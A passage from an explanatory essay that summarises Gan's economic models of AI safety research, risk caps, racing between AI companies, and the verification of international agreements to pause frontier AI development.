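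Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers have to halve the danger nearly six times. If companies put all their computing power into safety, and the research is as productive as Gan assumes in the central case, each halving takes 2.9 months and the work takes at least 17.2 months, which is within the 30 months available. If the research is half as productive, the work takes more than 34 months, and no rule can meet both the cap and the 30-month limit.

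Companies also have to develop the AI during those 30 months. Gan proposes that they spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow their original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so research that would have taken half of a company's computing power now takes an eighth, and the company can use the rest for more safety work. The table shows what the government can promise, depending on how unproductive safety research might be.

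| Lowest productivity the government can't rule out, compared with the central assumption | Can it promise both limits? | Chance of catastrophe at that productivity | Loss of AI services over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 57% | no | – | – |
| 57–69% | unknown | – | – |
| 69% | yes, with a year of safety research first | 8% | 13% |
| 100% | yes, with 7.5 months of safety research first | 8% | 4.1% |

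The plan that cuts the risk from 75 to 8 percent gives up only 13 percent of the value of five years' services, but customers get nothing for the first 30 months. The five-year loss seems small only because Gan expects the services after that to be far more valuable. A hospital that had come to rely on AI would have to manage without it for those two and a half years, and the companies would earn nothing from their models. Even the plan in the last row, which gives up less overall, loses about half the value of the first two years.

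Nobody has measured any of the main inputs. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the year's lead are the AI Futures Project's judgments. Other people think the danger is much smaller. For example, Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent.

The productivity of safety research is the least certain input. Gan inferred it from a judgment by the AI Futures Project, which thought that independent risk assessments and a government cap would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treated this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculated that, to achieve it, each month of ordinary safety work would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. If the forecasters had said 60 percent instead of 40, the same method would imply that researchers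 needed more than 31 months to meet the same cap, and the government could not keep both promises. So a government can't use the calculation to judge whether its plan is safe, but the calculation does show that it most needs to find out how productive safety research is.

A monthly cap can also sound stricter than it is. If the companies stayed exactly at Gan's cap for 30 months, the total chance of a catastrophe would be about 77 percent, slightly higher than at full speed. In his plans, the monthly risk mostly stays well below the cap until near the end. A limit on the risk over the whole period would be a clearer promise to the public.

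Governments also have to choose whether to accept more delay or more risk if safety research is less productive than expected. Under a risk cap, the delay grows. Gan's version delays development by 12 months at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half that productivity, and 52 months at a quarter. Minimum shares of computing power keep the dates fixed, so the risk grows instead. If safety research achieved nothing, these minimums would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people would live with dangerous models for longer. A long lag on research models would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of its delay comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit would adjust the pace to evidence about safety research, but a government that fears a rival may not be able to wait for that evidence.

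### Why companies race

Competition pushes AI companies to move too fast, so governments can't rely on it to set a sensible pace. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates the size of this effect for three companies that compete for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. A company that speeds up improves its own chance of winning but bears only a third of the companies' expected loss from the added danger. The racing companies get through the critical period in 18 months, while a common rule that served their joint interests would extend it to 69 months.

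By Gan's formula, companies that took 69 months would put less than 0.1 percent of their computing power into capability research, so the best common rule is almost a pause. The rule leaves out what customers lose by waiting, so it isn't a recommendation for society as a whole.

In Gan's model, companies move fast mostly because they compete to arrive first. Removing the gain from arriving first would achieve more than 90 percent of the reduction in catastrophe risk that the common rule would achieve. That share drops to 69 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent rather than 75, and it would be smaller still if the companies already had to bear all the danger they caused. The model can't show that real companies race for this reason, because Gan adjusted the strength of the competition until the companies chose the speed he had assumed. For critical periods shorter than about 13 months,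 no strength of competition produces that speed.

Safety audits don't stop this race. Even if a government made every company spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent, whereas the common rule would cut it to 4 percent. This is a serious weakness of the White House Accord, under which each company still gains just as much by going faster. A single company that slows down also achieves much less than a rule for everyone, because its rivals slow down only partly.

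Companies would also slow to the common pace if each published every discovery immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. However, foreign rivals and criminals could read the discoveries too, and companies would be tempted to keep the best ones secret. A law that binds every company seems more realistic. It would also protect managers who want to slow down, because their investors couldn't complain that a competitor hadn't slowed down.

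### Agreements between countries

A national law doesn't bind foreign companies, and a poorly chosen one could make the world less safe. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a risk cap or a lag on research models lowers the danger from the leading country's AI but raises the danger worldwide if a following country keeps racing. Both rules cause most of their delay late in development, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. Minimum shares of computing power spread the delay more evenly.

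The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause AI development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. If both countries pause, neither gains on the other, and both are safer. Each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

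Each country could still gain by cheating, so the agreement lasts only as long as inspectors can detect cheating in time for the other country to respond. Gan compares the cost of enough monitoring with what each country gains from the agreement. In his example, the gains cover the cost as long as the follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up in secret. As chips build up during the pause, the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months after about a year and a half.

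| Conditions of the agreement | How long it can last |
|---|---|
| Gan's basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do a matching amount of verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | it can't start |

Even the most favourable of these is much shorter than Plan A's five years, though the countries could make a pause last longer by also limiting new chips. The exact number of months depends on made-up values for what each country gains and loses. A pause would also be harder to enforce if the follower had as much computing power as the leader, because the follower could catch up in 4.4 months and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

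Gan's account of monitoring costs leaves out secrecy, which may be the biggest obstacle. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model may also learn about a country's military systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reviews possible verification methods, including limits on how fast groups of chips can exchange data. With slow enough connections, the chips could still run models that answer users' questions but would be much less useful for training a large model together. Inspectors could then check the connections without reading what the chips were computing.

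Countries have broken agreements that nobody could check. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. It was expanding that programme while the scientists at Asilomar were agreeing on how to contain their bacteria.
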